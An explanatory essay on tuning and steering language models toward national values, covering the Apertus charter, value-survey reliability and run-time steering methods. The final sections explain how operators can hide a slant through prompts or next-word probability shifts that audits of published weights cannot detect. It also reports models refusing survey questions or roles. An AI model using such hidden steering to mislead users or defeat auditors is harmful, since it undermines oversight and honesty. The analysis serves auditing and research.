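Apertus, a Swiss model trained from scratch by a team from ETH Zurich, EPFL and the national supercomputing centre, has a published statement of the values it is meant to follow. According to the technical report on its first version, *Apertus* (2025), the team wrote this Swiss AI Charter because ready-made preference data generally don't account for the values of a specific population. The charter's 11 articles take up a little over two pages and draw on Swiss constitutional values such as neutrality, consensus-building, federalism and multilingualism. Under one article, the model should support fair and constructive group decisions. Most of the others cover matters like clear writing, verified facts and refusing harmful requests, and would fit a charter from almost any country.

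After writing the charter, the team asked 163 Swiss residents how far chatbots should follow each article. Excluding those who were neutral or unsure, 97.3 percent agreed on average, and even the least popular article, on not giving licensed professional advice, reached 92.6 percent. This suggests that few people in Switzerland object to the charter. It is weaker evidence for the team's conclusion that the charter captures shared Swiss values, because the team did not ask people elsewhere, who might have agreed just as readily, and did not offer respondents an alternative charter. Respondents ranked facts and sound reasoning as most important, and collective decision-making, arguably the most Swiss of the eleven articles, among the least important.

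In preference training, the team scored answers against the charter only for controversial prompts. Qwen3-32B, a model from Alibaba, sorted prompts into ordinary ones, which have one correct answer, and controversial ones, whose answer depends on ideology. Its labels matched those of human volunteers, all from ETH Zurich and EPFL, 73 percent of the time. The volunteers were unanimous on only 52 percent of the prompts. After adding some prompts from other collections, the team had 380,537 ordinary prompts and 72,698 controversial ones. An existing scoring model, trained on general human preferences, rated the answers to the ordinary prompts. For the controversial ones, Qwen3-32B received the full charter, the question and an answer, and rated the answer from 1 to 9.

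The rating takes account of the judge's uncertainty. If the judge gives a 60 percent probability to a 7 and 40 percent to an 8, for example, the answer scores 7.4. The team then compared this score with the scores of ten answers that Apertus itself had written to the same question:

reward = share of the ten answers that score no higher

An answer that equals or beats eight of the ten gets a reward of 0.8. Training makes answers near the top of this ranking more likely and answers near the bottom less likely. The team also introduced the charter through 226 questions and answers in the fine-tuning data, a charter-based persona for other models to use when writing candidate answers, and a summary in the recommended system prompt.

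Swiss researchers wrote the principles, but a Chinese model applied them to tens of thousands of disputed questions. This could matter a good deal for a question about Taiwan, though it probably matters little for a principle about clear writing.

Version 1.5 came out in October 2026 with a separate charter stage, which Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) describe in *Apertus 1.5*. The model answers a question, and a newer Qwen model reads the answer alongside the charter and writes advice on how to follow the charter more closely. The training program calculates the probability the model would give each token of its answer if it saw this advice with the question. It then trains the model towards those probabilities when it sees only the question, so the model learns to answer as though it had received the advice. The stage used 8,354 English safety prompts and took two hours on 128 chips.

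The charter stage raised the smaller Apertus model's charter score less than earlier training unrelated to the charter. On the team's own measure of charter alignment, the model rose from 34.3 to 56.8 percent during training on helpfulness ratings, then to 66.7 percent during the charter stage. The team released the larger model without the charter stage because a first attempt had damaged its mathematical ability, and that model still scored 72.2 percent. Xu and colleagues later traced the damage to a mismatched tokenizer setting, and a corrected run raised charter alignment by only 2.4 percent. The charter evidently overlaps heavily with what developers anywhere would call a good answer, so a high score is weak evidence that a model reflects specifically Swiss values.

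### Steering to a chosen attribute

Sorensen and colleagues' definition of steerable pluralism makes the goal of such training more exact. If M(*x*, *a*) is the model's answer to a question *x* given an attribute *a*, then M(*x*, *a*) should faithfully reflect *a* for every attribute in a chosen set *A*. For a national variant, the developer picks one attribute *n* and trains the model to answer M(*x*, *n*) even when the user supplies only *x*. The charter stage of Apertus 1.5 does almost exactly this, with the charter-based advice as *n*.

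Testing whether an answer faithfully reflects an attribute is the difficult part. Sorensen and colleagues point out that an ethical theory may allow only one faithful answer to a dilemma, while members of a population can disagree about the answer.

Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2025), in *Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment*, tested several ways of training a model to be steerable, using two data sets. Value Kaleidoscope pairs 31,000 scenarios, such as stealing food to feed orphans, with moral perspectives, for a total of 218,000 pairs. For each pair, the model has to classify the perspective as supporting the action, opposing it or doing neither. OpinionQA has 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans. The model is given a question and a group, such as liberals, and has to pick the answer that most members of the group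 chose.

The researchers trained two small open-weight models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They fine-tuned the models on correct answers alone, on answers preceded by human-written reasoning, and on answers preceded by reasoning written by GPT-4.1 Mini. They also used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a method developers apply to mathematics, where a program can check the result. The model writes out its reasoning and then an answer, several times for each question. Each attempt scores 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The table gives the percentage of correct answers that Zhang and colleagues report.

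| Method | Llama 3 8B, Value Kaleidoscope | Llama 3 8B, OpinionQA | Qwen2.5 7B, Value Kaleidoscope | Qwen2.5 7B, OpinionQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to reason, no training | 62.4 | 53.5 | 65.5 | 55.7 |
| Fine-tuning on answers only | 77.1 | 67.7 | 78.8 | 69.4 |
| Fine-tuning on human reasoning | 78.7 | – | 79.4 | – |
| Fine-tuning on synthetic reasoning | 76.9 | 65.8 | 76.1 | 66.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 81.1 | 72.3 | 81.3 | 70.2 |

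Reinforcement learning did best throughout, and with it both small models beat GPT-4.1, which scored 76.5 and 66.3 percent without special training. An earlier method, in which a general model consults a pool of models tuned to different communities, had reached 63.3 percent on Value Kaleidoscope with Llama 3 8B. Reinforcement learning also needed only 10 to 30 percent of the training examples to match the other kinds of fine-tuning on Llama. With Qwen on OpinionQA, however, it beat fine-tuning on answers alone by only 0.8 points, although the gap was 13.9 points on a measure that gives rare and common answer classes equal weight.

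The trained model's written reasoning often did not make its answer clear. Given only the situation and the reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet inferred the Llama model's OpinionQA answer 70.3 percent of the time, compared with 95.7 percent when the reasoning came from GPT-4.1. Zhang and colleagues think the training encouraged the model to weigh several viewpoints before answering, and the 20 unclear examples they read by hand fit this explanation. Still, it would be hard to audit a national model by reading reasoning like this.

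The experiments took at most 2,000 hours in total on Nvidia A100 chips, less than a tenth of the chip-hours that Amália's continued pretraining took on newer hardware. Labelled data is scarcer than computing time. The method needs thousands of examples of what each group believes, and without them Zhang and colleagues expect no gain over the pool of community models. Survey data can also do harm. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, cites work by Adilazuarda and others in which training on the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll, could make a model's portrayals of different cultures more alike and weaken its factual knowledge.

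### The majority, the spread and the official line

OpinionQA records how all the members of a group answered, but the test counts only their most common answer as correct. In the invented country from earlier, 60% of adults say that grown children should pay for their parents' care, 30% say that the state should, and 10% say that it depends on the family. The test would therefore count the answers of 40% of adults as wrong. Suppose also that the government's official position is that the state should pay.

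Total variation distance measures how far a model's answers are from the population's. For each possible answer, take the difference between the model's share and the population's share, ignoring the sign, then add up the differences and halve the sum:

TV = ½ × Σ |model's share − population's share|

A distance of 0 means the shares are identical, and 1 means they do not overlap. For a model that always says the children should pay, the distance is ½ × (0.40 + 0.30 + 0.10) = 0.40. The next table compares three invented models, including this one.

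| The model follows | Children pay | State pays | It depends | Distance from population | Score if the majority answer is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The majority | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.40 | 100% |
| The spread of views | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0 | 60% |
| The official view | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.70 | 0% |

Each developer could truthfully say that its model reflects the national view. The majority model is perfectly steered on the OpinionQA measure, yet it never gives the answer that 40 percent of the country would give. The model that reproduces the spread of views scores only moderately on that measure. The model that follows the official line matches neither the majority nor the spread of views, but it would do well on a test that treated the government's positions as the correct answers. The phrase "aligned with national values" could describe all three models, so a developer who uses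 it should say which meaning is intended.

Averages can also hide the difference. If half of a country picks 1 on a five-point scale and half picks 5, its average is 3, the same as in a country where everyone picks 3. Sorensen and colleagues therefore advise researchers to compare whole distributions. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) found that changes to a prompt that help a model predict individual respondents can make the overall spread of its answers less accurate.

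A country's total can in turn hide the views of its regions and minorities. The 30 percent who want the state to pay might include nearly everyone in one province. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, asks researchers to state whether success is defined by the judgments of the whole population, a country or region, or a subgroup. For a national model, that means deciding whether a good match to the national total can make up for a bad match to the province.

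### Fixed criteria and sampled disagreement

Chinese research on value alignment often starts with criteria fixed in advance, while Western research more often starts with a sample of people who disagree. CValues, a Chinese test from 2023, covers safety and responsibility. *Beyond Single-Sentence Prompts* (2025) describes CValues' tasks as too simple for current models and introduces a successor, C-Plus Values, which uses adversarial dialogues and stories. The new format is harder, but it still tests whether a model avoids unsafe and irresponsible answers.

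In *C-VARC*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2025) built a much larger resource, a corpus of 257,609 short rules of behaviour. They began with China's 12 official core socialist values, among them patriotism, civility and the rule of law, and expanded them into 50 narrower ones with experts' help. They then used Qwen2.5-72B to extract rules from sources such as the *People's Daily* and posts from the question-and-answer site Zhihu. Forty annotators reviewed 36,000 of the rules. Their checks included whether each rule conflicted with the official framework, which did not measure whether they agreed with the rule themselves. When two annotators disagreed, a third settled the case.

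The researchers also wrote scenarios on six sensitive themes and asked five other Chinese annotators to choose among an answer based on a C-VARC rule, an answer based on an American collection of rules, and a distractor. The annotators chose the C-VARC answer every time on drugs and 86 percent of the time on politics, where individual rates ranged from 68 to 96 percent. Models disagreed far more than the annotators did. On politics, Qwen2.5-72B chose the C-VARC answer 86 percent of the time and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro chose it 25 percent of the time. Five annotators are too few to represent China, but the variation among them suggests that a single set of preferred answers reflects people's views less well on politics than on drugs.

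Wu and colleagues then fine-tuned two small models on 5,000 questions and answers. A DeepSeek model wrote each question around a C-VARC rule, then answered it separately without seeing the rule. The rules therefore determined the situations, but the judgments came from DeepSeek's default behavior. On CMoralEval, a Chinese test of moral judgment, Qwen3-8B rose from 81.5 to 86.1 percent and Llama 3.1 8B from 62.9 to 66.0. When DeepSeek instead wrote the questions from abstract value labels such as "patriotism", Llama's score fell to 53.1. Training on questions about concrete situations seems to work better than training on questions written from value labels.

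In the same experiment, Llama, an American model, scored 92.5 percent on CValues before any Chinese fine-tuning. Most of what the test measures must therefore be safety and responsibility that American developers also train for. Developers can't learn much from it about whether a model has specifically Chinese values.

Parts of the Chinese work do leave room for disagreement. Wu and colleagues paired conflicting C-VARC rules to generate 404,505 dilemmas with no single correct answer. They gave 10,998 of these to 17 models, which were not unanimous in 65 percent of cases. But this is disagreement among models, and the dilemmas consist of approved rules. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not cover all the values or individual preferences in Chinese society.

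On the Western side, Parappan and Henao (2026), in *Labels have Human Values*, built a method that preserves disagreement among the raters who label the training data. Suppose one group of raters calls a certain kind of joke harmful 80 percent of the time and another group 20 percent. A majority vote or an average would hide both figures. Parappan and Henao group the raters' judgments by the reasons the raters gave, by an established list of human values, or by traits such as age and ethnicity. They train a model so that its predicted rates match the actual rates within each group. In their tests, the method predicted judgments and preserved minority views better than existing methods. The model predicts how people will judge a text and does not write answers, but a developer could use such predictions to score a chatbot's answers.

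Western researchers also fix criteria in advance. The Apertus charter is a clear case, and the American collections from which Wu and colleagues took some of their rules consist of written norms too. Zhang and colleagues began with a full record of disagreement and reduced it to one correct answer per group. Nor does sampling guarantee a free choice of values, since whoever pays for the survey decides what it asks. The more important difference is whether ordinary people's answers can change the target. In C-VARC they could lead to a correction of a rule, but the 12 values themselves were never in question. (This is separate from the question banks that Chinese providers must use by law.)

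### How reliable tests of a model's values are

Researchers usually test whether tuning has worked by giving a model a questionnaire designed for people and comparing its answers with a population's. The results often depend heavily on how they ask. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) put 180 opinion questions to five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for an option's number instead of its text. These changes, which don't alter a question's meaning, often moved a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries.

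Khan and colleagues also re-examined an earlier finding that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries above lives in others. That finding came from making the model choose between two options. GPT-4o again favoured some countries when given a four-point scale with no neutral answer, but it chose "no preference" in every comparison when given a fifth, neutral option.

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, tried to measure the size of the problem. They asked 12 models ten questions from the surveys behind the Inglehart–Welzel map, which places countries on two scales, from survival to self-expression and from traditional to secular values. For each model and question, they calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

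ratio = (spread across repeated runs + spread across prompt wordings) ÷ spread between models

A ratio above 1 means that noise exceeds the differences the test is supposed to detect, which happened for 49 of the 117 usable pairs of model and question (42 percent). Changing the tone of the prompt from neutral to friendly or combative moved one Mistral model by 2.4 units on the map, about as far as some countries are from each other, while another model hardly moved. AceGPT, an Arabic-language model and the closest thing to a national variant in the group, declined to answer some questions, including the one about national pride, so the researchers couldn't place it on the map.

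The ratio is a harsh test, partly because a high value can have two causes. A model may answer erratically, or all 12 models may answer so similarly that even a little noise exceeds the differences between them. Nguyen and Ahmad also added the two kinds of noise together, so their figure is an upper limit. One familiar result still held under neutral prompts, where every model they could place landed in the self-expressive half of the map, including the Chinese ones. The Western lean seems real, but the exact position of any one model does not mean much.

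How a model generates its answers also affects how closely they match a population's. Libovický compared four small models with World Values Survey data. When a Mistral model reasoned first and Libovický randomly sampled many answers, they differed from Americans' answers, on average, by about as much as two Western countries differ from each other. When the model always chose the most probable next word, the gap was more than twice the gap between Germany and Iran.

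Even the good match was misleading, because it didn't capture how people's opinions correlate. For example, people who want religion to play a larger part in society are also more likely to want mothers of young children to stay at home. The Mistral model's answers correlated quite differently, and on Libovický's measure of these correlations, the model was further from Americans than any two populations in the comparison were from each other. A developer that tuned a model to match the national average on each question could likewise produce a set of opinions that are each typical of the country but that hardly anyone there holds together. Libovický recommends letting the model reason, drawing dozens of samples and using several measures.

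Other researchers have found more stable answers. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash gave almost exactly the same answers across ten runs of the same prompt, although GPT-5.4-mini was less consistent. Random variation therefore need not be a large problem with newer models, but changes in a prompt's wording can still affect the answers. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) reports an experiment with five versions of each prompt. Scores on a values questionnaire varied by 9.3 percent of their average, but decisions in concrete scenarios varied by only 2.5 percent. This suggests testing what a model would do in a situation instead of asking what it values.

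Scenarios do not guarantee stable results, however. Khan and colleagues had models choose between job applicants whose cover letters expressed different cultural values, and the models' preferences shifted considerably when they had to give reasons first. Khan and colleagues may have found less stability because they changed more than the wording. People also answer differently when the framing or order of survey questions changes, as *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) acknowledges, so it would be unreasonable to expect perfect consistency from a model. Khan and colleagues do not consider cultural tests fundamentally invalid.

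A better standard is to check a questionnaire's stability before drawing conclusions from it. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) gave eight models the same questionnaires ten times and compared the variation within each model with the differences between models. All eight models agreed on 53 of the 119 positions in one survey, so repeating the survey could not distinguish them on those positions.

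The developer of a national variant can ask the base model and the tuned version the same questions, in many wordings, and compare the answers. This is easier than placing an unfamiliar model on a map of the world's values, because some of the questionnaire's quirks will affect both versions. The developer should also count refusals, because a model that stops answering questions about abortion or national pride has changed even if its remaining scores have not. Khan and colleagues recommend that researchers register the design of such tests in advance. Otherwise, a ministry or company that wants to announce a close match with the nation's values could try many prompts and publish the most flattering result.

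## Steering one shared model while it runs

Tuning produces a separate model for each set of values. A company serving fifty countries would have to train, test and host fifty models, and many countries lack the data or staff for even one. Run-time steering lets all the countries share one base model. The main methods differ in how much access to the model they require.

| Method | What the operator supplies | What changes | Access needed |
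|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | A description of a country or value | The text the model reads before the question | Ordinary use, even of a closed model |
| Community models | Small models trained on text from particular groups | The comments the shared model reads before it answers | Ordinary use, and for some purposes its word probabilities |
| Add-on weights | A small set of extra parameters for each country | The calculation in each adapted layer | The model's parameters |
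| Internal-state shift | A list of numbers representing a value | The model's intermediate results | Control of the running model |
| Probability shift | A rule that scores possible next words | The odds of each next word | The word scores, and control over how the next word is chosen |

### Prompts that name a country

The easiest method is to add a sentence to the system prompt, such as an instruction to answer as a person living in Vietnam. This relies on what the model learned about Vietnam in training, which may be more than its usual answers show. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal state of Google's Gemma 2 9B to identify which of 22 countries a statement about culture came from. The classifier scored 53.2 percent, compared with 4.5 percent for guessing. Yet when a prompt named no country, models overwhelmingly defaulted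 to English-speaking cultures.

Naming a country in the prompt usually helps, though more for some countries than others. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) found that it brought seven of eight models closer to the cultural profiles of six countries taken together. The United States was the best match with or without the prompt. Claude Opus 4 and Mistral Large still did poorly at matching any country closely, though each matched some loosely.

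Giving a model a longer description of a country may not bring its choices closer to those of people there. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) compared models' choices with those of people in 20 countries, using dilemmas in which a driverless car must hit one of two groups of people or animals. It measured the distance between their choices on six attributes, such as the age and number of those spared, with zero meaning a perfect match. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 0.454 without steering and 0.452 with a paragraph on the country's average values. Prompting it to answer as six different kinds of people reduced the distance to 0.364.

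Detailed profiles worked better in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (Dang, Kieu and Masud, 2026), where they consistently outperformed a one-line instruction, especially for Vietnam and India. The difference may be because the profiles and test questions came from the same international survey, which has little to do with car crashes.

Prompts can also fail more visibly, when a model refuses to answer or exaggerates its persona. When Dang and colleagues put survey questions directly to a small Llama model, it refused 10 percent of the time with the one-line instruction and 30 percent with the detailed profile. Dao-Sy and colleagues cite 2025 work by Kim and others in which a persona, such as a political identity, shifted a model's moral decisions substantially more than the same trait shifts people's.

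### Community models and add-on weights

An operator who doubts that the shared model represents a community accurately can train a second model to represent it. In *Modular Pluralism*, Feng, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned six copies of Mistral 7B, a small open model, on mostly American news and social media from the left, centre and right. Each community model comments on the user's question, and a larger model then uses the comments in one of three ways.

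For an Overton pluralistic answer, it summarizes them all. For a steerable one, it picks the comment that best fits the requested attribute and bases its answer on that. For a distributional one, it answers separately after reading each comment, and the program averages the resulting probabilities:

d = Σ wᵢdᵢ

Here dᵢ is the model's set of answer probabilities when given community i's comment, and wᵢ is that community's share of the population. Suppose 60 percent of a country is rural and 40 percent urban. Given the rural comment, the model assigns an 80 percent probability to the answer that grown children should pay for their parents' care. Given the urban comment, it assigns 30 percent. The combined probability is 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 30 = 60 percent.

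An operator can add a community model without altering the larger model, which can be closed. With ChatGPT as the larger model, accuracy on Value Kaleidoscope's three-way questions rose from 60 to 73 percent. Adding a community model for African culture brought the system's answers 6.7 percent closer to survey responses from Nigeria and Kenya, and adding one for Asian culture brought its answers 5.2 percent closer to responses from Japan and India.

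The main weakness is that the larger model still writes the answer. Feng and colleagues found that only about 51 percent of the community models' comments appeared in the final answers, and about a third of the sentences contained material from none of them. A minority group that supplied its own model could not be sure that users would read its view. The method also takes more computing, since several models have to run for each question. A model trained on hateful posts could be added as easily as any other. *Whispers of Many Shores* (2025) describes a later design that consults only a few culture-specific experts, chosen partly by the user's attributes. That should save computing, but a system with wrong information about the user would consult the wrong experts.

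Add-on weights put the local material inside the model instead. The usual technique is low-rank adaptation, the fine-tuning method from the earlier example. For that example's layer of 25 million parameters, add-ons for 22 countries would total about 7 million parameters, compared with 550 million for 22 full copies of the layer. The operator trains each add-on once and can then switch between them without changing the base model.

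*Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) uses a single Qwen model from Alibaba and trains separate add-ons for different countries and data sets. It trains the survey-based add-ons on each country's most frequent answer, so they follow the majority.

Someone also has to choose which add-on to use. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes OpinionGPT, which lets the user pick from eleven perspectives based on geography, politics, gender or age. *CoCoA* (2026) uses a separate add-on for each of ten language settings, so the text's setting must be known. Its developers therefore tried a single add-on for all ten, which achieved about 91 percent of the reduction in their main bias score that the separate add-ons did. On a second measure, where 50 is balanced, the single add-on scored 56.2, leaning towards foreign cultures, while the separate add-ons scored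 50.3. Part of this overshoot may come from the settings interfering with each other in the same parameters. *CuMA* (2026) tries to prevent such interference by mixing several add-ons in proportions that depend on the user's demographic group.

### Shifting the internal state

As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers that the next layer takes as input. An operator can steer the model while it runs by adding to those numbers. Dang and colleagues did this along the two scales of the Inglehart–Welzel map, which run from traditional to secular values and from survival to self-expression. They first turned survey questions into dilemmas. For example, they turned a question about the importance of religion into a choice about whether a company should replace religious holidays with elective ones.

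They ran each dilemma through the model twice, once with the traditional choice and once with the secular one, and subtracted one set of internal numbers from the other. The average difference over many dilemmas gave a steering vector *v*. When the model later answers a question, the program changes the internal state *h* to

h′ = h + αv

A positive α pushes the answers towards secular values and a negative α pushes them towards traditional ones. The vector contains no information about any country. The researchers used three small open-weight models and chose the α that brought the model closest to the survey position of Denmark, India, Mexico or Vietnam.

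Increasing α beyond about 0.5 to 0.6 had no further effect. For every unit a model shifted on the intended scale, it also shifted 0.72 to 0.81 units on the other. Part of this is realistic, since the two scales have a correlation of 0.47 across real countries. But it also makes it hard to match a country that is secular and cares little for self-expression. Combining the vector with a detailed country prompt gave the closest match on average and reduced the unwanted shift in the Llama model to 0.53 units per intended unit.

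The shift can also damage the model's other abilities. With the worst combination of prompt and vector, Gemma's accuracy on a general-knowledge exam fell from 60.8 percent to 53.0 percent, although the other two models lost no more than about three points. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites earlier work by Tan and others in which a vector that worked on some inputs had no effect or the opposite effect on others. An operator therefore has to test a vector on many kinds of question before relying on it.

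### Shifting the odds of the next word

Before a model chooses each token, it assigns every possible token a score. To turn scores into probabilities, the program raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total. Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, gives the general formula for changing the scores first:

z′ = z + λs

Here *z* is the model's own score, *s* is how much the operator's rule favours that token, and λ is the strength of the shift.

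Suppose a user asks about a new regulation, and the model is equally likely to describe it as a safeguard for consumers or as a burden on business. To keep the arithmetic simple, treat each framing as a single choice with a score of 0. The operator adds a shift of 1 to the safeguard framing:

- Safeguard: e¹ ÷ (e¹ + e⁰) = 2.718 ÷ 3.718 ≈ 73 percent
- Burden: e⁰ ÷ (e¹ + e⁰) = 1 ÷ 3.718 ≈ 27 percent

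A shift of 2 would give 88 and 12 percent. Each additional unit of shift multiplies the odds by 2.718, so the change in percentage depends on the starting point. A framing the model would have used 10 percent of the time rises only to about 23 percent after a shift of 1.

Both framings remain possible, and both may be accurate. A user who asks the question several times would probably see each of them, so the steering is harder to notice than a filter that blocks one framing outright. Because a framing is spread over many words, the operator needs a rule, such as a trained classifier, to identify which framing an unfinished sentence is likely to express. If the rule gets this wrong, it will favour the wrong words.

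Applying the same shift to every question has little effect. When Dao-Sy and colleagues applied one fixed shift per country to Phi-4, its distance from people's answers to the crash dilemmas fell from 0.454 to 0.439. Shifting its internal state reduced the distance to 0.430. Their own method, DISCA, adjusts each answer separately. It gets the model's scores under four personas built from survey data, three for different age groups and one for the whole country, and moves the answer towards the average of those scores. It then pulls the answer towards the average of its earlier answers for that country. This reduced Phi-4's distance to 0.346, and the distance also fell for the six other models they tested.

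Much of that improvement has little to do with the particular country. Giving DISCA the profile of a random or very different country raised the distance for a small Qwen model by at most 0.003, although the method had reduced it by about 0.09. For a larger Qwen model, the increase was about 0.02. Less extreme choices also score better on this measure, so a method can improve its score for every country just by making a model more moderate. Anyone who claims to have steered a model towards Vietnam should check how well the same model matches Vietnam when steered towards another country.

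### VALUEFLOW and the strength of a value

An operator may want a model to give a little more weight to tradition without turning it into a strict traditionalist. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) built tools for requesting and measuring a value at a chosen strength. The Seoul National University researchers did the work partly within South Korea's Sovereign AI Foundation Model Project, organized by the Ministry of Science and ICT. None of the ten models they tested was Korean.

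In VALUEFLOW, the value target is a list of pairs, each consisting of a value *a* and an intensity λ. (This λ is a target for the finished answer, not the strength of a probability shift.) A model is steerable in this sense if its answer *y* to a question *x* expresses each value at about the requested intensity:

I(y | x, aᵢ) ≈ λᵢ

The researchers used 32 values from four traditions: 12 basic values such as security and benevolence, six moral foundations such as fairness, seven duties such as gratitude, and seven groups of human rights.

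Measuring intensity took most of the effort. When several models rated the same text from −10 to 10, they often disagreed even about whether it supported or opposed a value. Comparisons between texts were more consistent, so Kim and colleagues collected 10,000 texts for each value and had models judge which of two texts supported it more. They then fitted scores to the results, so that a text scored higher if it was often chosen over other high-scoring texts. For example, a text about rescuing people from concentration camps scored 8.5 on benevolence.

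To score a new answer, Gemma 3 27B ranks it among five texts with known scores, and repeats this three times with different texts. In a separate check, human evaluators agreed with the resulting order in 85 percent of pairs. Scores are only meaningful within one value, so a 7 for security can't be compared with a 7 for fairness.

The researchers mostly steered the models with prompts. In one kind of prompt, they told the model that it was a person who strongly values, slightly values, slightly rejects or strongly rejects something. In the other, they gave it three short texts expressing the value at the chosen strength and asked it to infer the user's outlook. They put 500 questions to each model and compared its steered answers with its normal ones.

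Grok 4, Gemma 3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4 shifted the most in both directions. GPT-4.1, Qwen3, Mistral 3.1 and gpt-oss shifted moderately. Phi-4 and Claude Sonnet 4 shifted little, especially when told to reject a value. One question was whether to give money to charity or spend it on a luxury. When the models were told to strongly reject the well-being of people close to them, Gemini kept the money, Claude declined to play the role, and Phi-4 proposed splitting it. Claude and Phi-4 both resisted, but only Claude refused often. An operator who used the same prompt with several base models would therefore get quite different results.

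Some values were also harder to shift than others. Hedonism was easy to raise but hard to lower. Conformity hardly moved in either direction, although the wording of the instruction mattered. On one set of questions, telling models to reject conformity left their average score at 4.7, while telling them to reject its two components, following rules and not upsetting others, lowered it to −1.7.

Combining values caused more problems. When a prompt specified five values at once, the one marked as strongly held dominated the answer, while those marked as rejected mostly moved towards neutral. National outlooks involve several values, so a profile with one strongly held value could produce a model that expresses little else.

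Kim and colleagues also tested whether value profiles help predict the survey answers of 22 American demographic groups. They built each profile from 5 percent of the OpinionQA data and put it in the prompt. The table shows how often three models picked a group's most common answer, averaged over all groups.

| Model | Group's name only (%) | Community models (%) | Value profile (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
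| Qwen3 32B | 56.6 | 39.3 | 59.1 |
| Phi-4 14B | 51.2 | 43.2 | 55.7 |
| GLM-4 32B | 56.8 | 47.7 | 59.1 |

The profiles raised accuracy by 2 to 5 points over naming the group alone. The gain was uneven. With Phi-4, the profile raised accuracy by 13 points on religious groups but lowered it by 3 on regional ones. Modular Pluralism, the method with community models, did worse than using no special method, although Feng and colleagues had found that it helped older models. Newer models may already contain more information about these groups than the small community models do.

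The effect of a prompt also wears off. When Gemma and Qwen received an instruction about benevolence only at the start of a 100-turn conversation, their answers gradually drifted back towards neutral. An operator can repeat the instruction during the conversation. Testing a steered model with single questions would overestimate how well it keeps to its values in long conversations. Shifting Qwen's internal state had a weaker effect than prompting, so for now even an operator with full control of a model may do best with a well-written prompt.

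### Prompts that favour the government

*When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (Samway, Takagi and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of prompt to test how models judge government restrictions. GPT-4.1 wrote 144 scenarios based on 24 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. For each article, it wrote about a mild and a severe restriction, each set in normal times, during civil unrest and after a natural disaster. In one scenario, security forces hold people for long periods without charge on the basis of secret intelligence. In another, hurricane survivors in government shelters have to wear wristbands that track their movements.

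The researchers translated the scenarios from English into Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Romanian, Russian, Spanish and Zulu, which made 1,152 scenarios in total. They asked eleven models whether each action was acceptable, and GPT-4.1 scored the written answers from 1 (strong rejection) to 5 (strong approval). Even without a system prompt, most models approved of more restrictions in Chinese and Hindi than in English. GPT-3.5's average ranged from 2.82 in Spanish to 4.6 in Hindi.

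They then repeated the test in English, Romanian and Chinese with two system prompts. One described the model as "a staunch defender of individual rights and personal freedoms", and the other as "a staunch defender of government authority and social control". In English, the average scores under the two prompts differed by 3.10 points out of a possible 4, so changing that one sentence moved a typical model most of the way from rejecting these restrictions to approving them.

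Gemma 3 27B was among the least approving models without a prompt, averaging 2.27, but it averaged close to 5 under the government-authority prompt. A model's usual answers therefore don't indicate how easily an operator can change them. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged only 2.4 under the same prompt in English, but the prompts changed its answers much more in Romanian and Chinese. Samway and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's safety training in English may not carry over fully to other languages. Claude was also hard to steer in VALUEFLOW's main tests, but the tests in Arabic, Chinese and Korean covered only Gemma, Mistral and Qwen. Anyone who relies on a model's resistance to steering should test it in the language its users speak.

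People disagree about these cases too, so the scores are more useful for comparing models than for judging them. Four graduate students rated 20 of the scenarios, and their individual averages ranged from 2.10 to 3.60. The two prompts are also deliberately extreme. Gemma gave the answers its assigned perspective called for, as steerable pluralism requires. The researchers queried the models between June and October 2025, and newer models may respond differently.

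### Why the published model reveals so little

Developers often publish a model's parameters so that outsiders can test it. The service people use combines those parameters with prompts, add-ons and shifts, none of which change the published file. Camargo argues that testing a model therefore doesn't test the deployed system. An auditor could download a national model, find its answers balanced, and be unable to tell from the file that the government's own chatbot favours one framing of every new law.

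Testing the chatbot directly would reveal the slant but not where it came from. Camargo proves this with the formula for probability shifts. Suppose a model gives three answers 60, 30 and 10 percent of the time, and an operator wants 20, 70 and 10 percent. With λ set to 1, the necessary shift for each answer is the natural logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one:

- First answer: ln(20 ÷ 60) ≈ −1.10
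- Second answer: ln(70 ÷ 30) ≈ 0.85
- Third answer: ln(10 ÷ 10) = 0

No number of questions can distinguish the steered model from one that gives 20, 70 and 10 percent without steering, because both give each answer with the same probability. The same calculation works for any target, as long as the original model gives some probability to every answer the operator wants to keep.

An auditor who has both the published model and access to the service can ask each the same questions and look for topics on which their answers differ. But a difference could come from a hidden prompt, retrieved documents, further training or a probability shift. A user may be able to get a chatbot to reveal its system prompt, but shifts to the model's internal state or word scores add no text that could be revealed. Operators can also change their rules at any time, so an audit from March may not describe the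 service in April.

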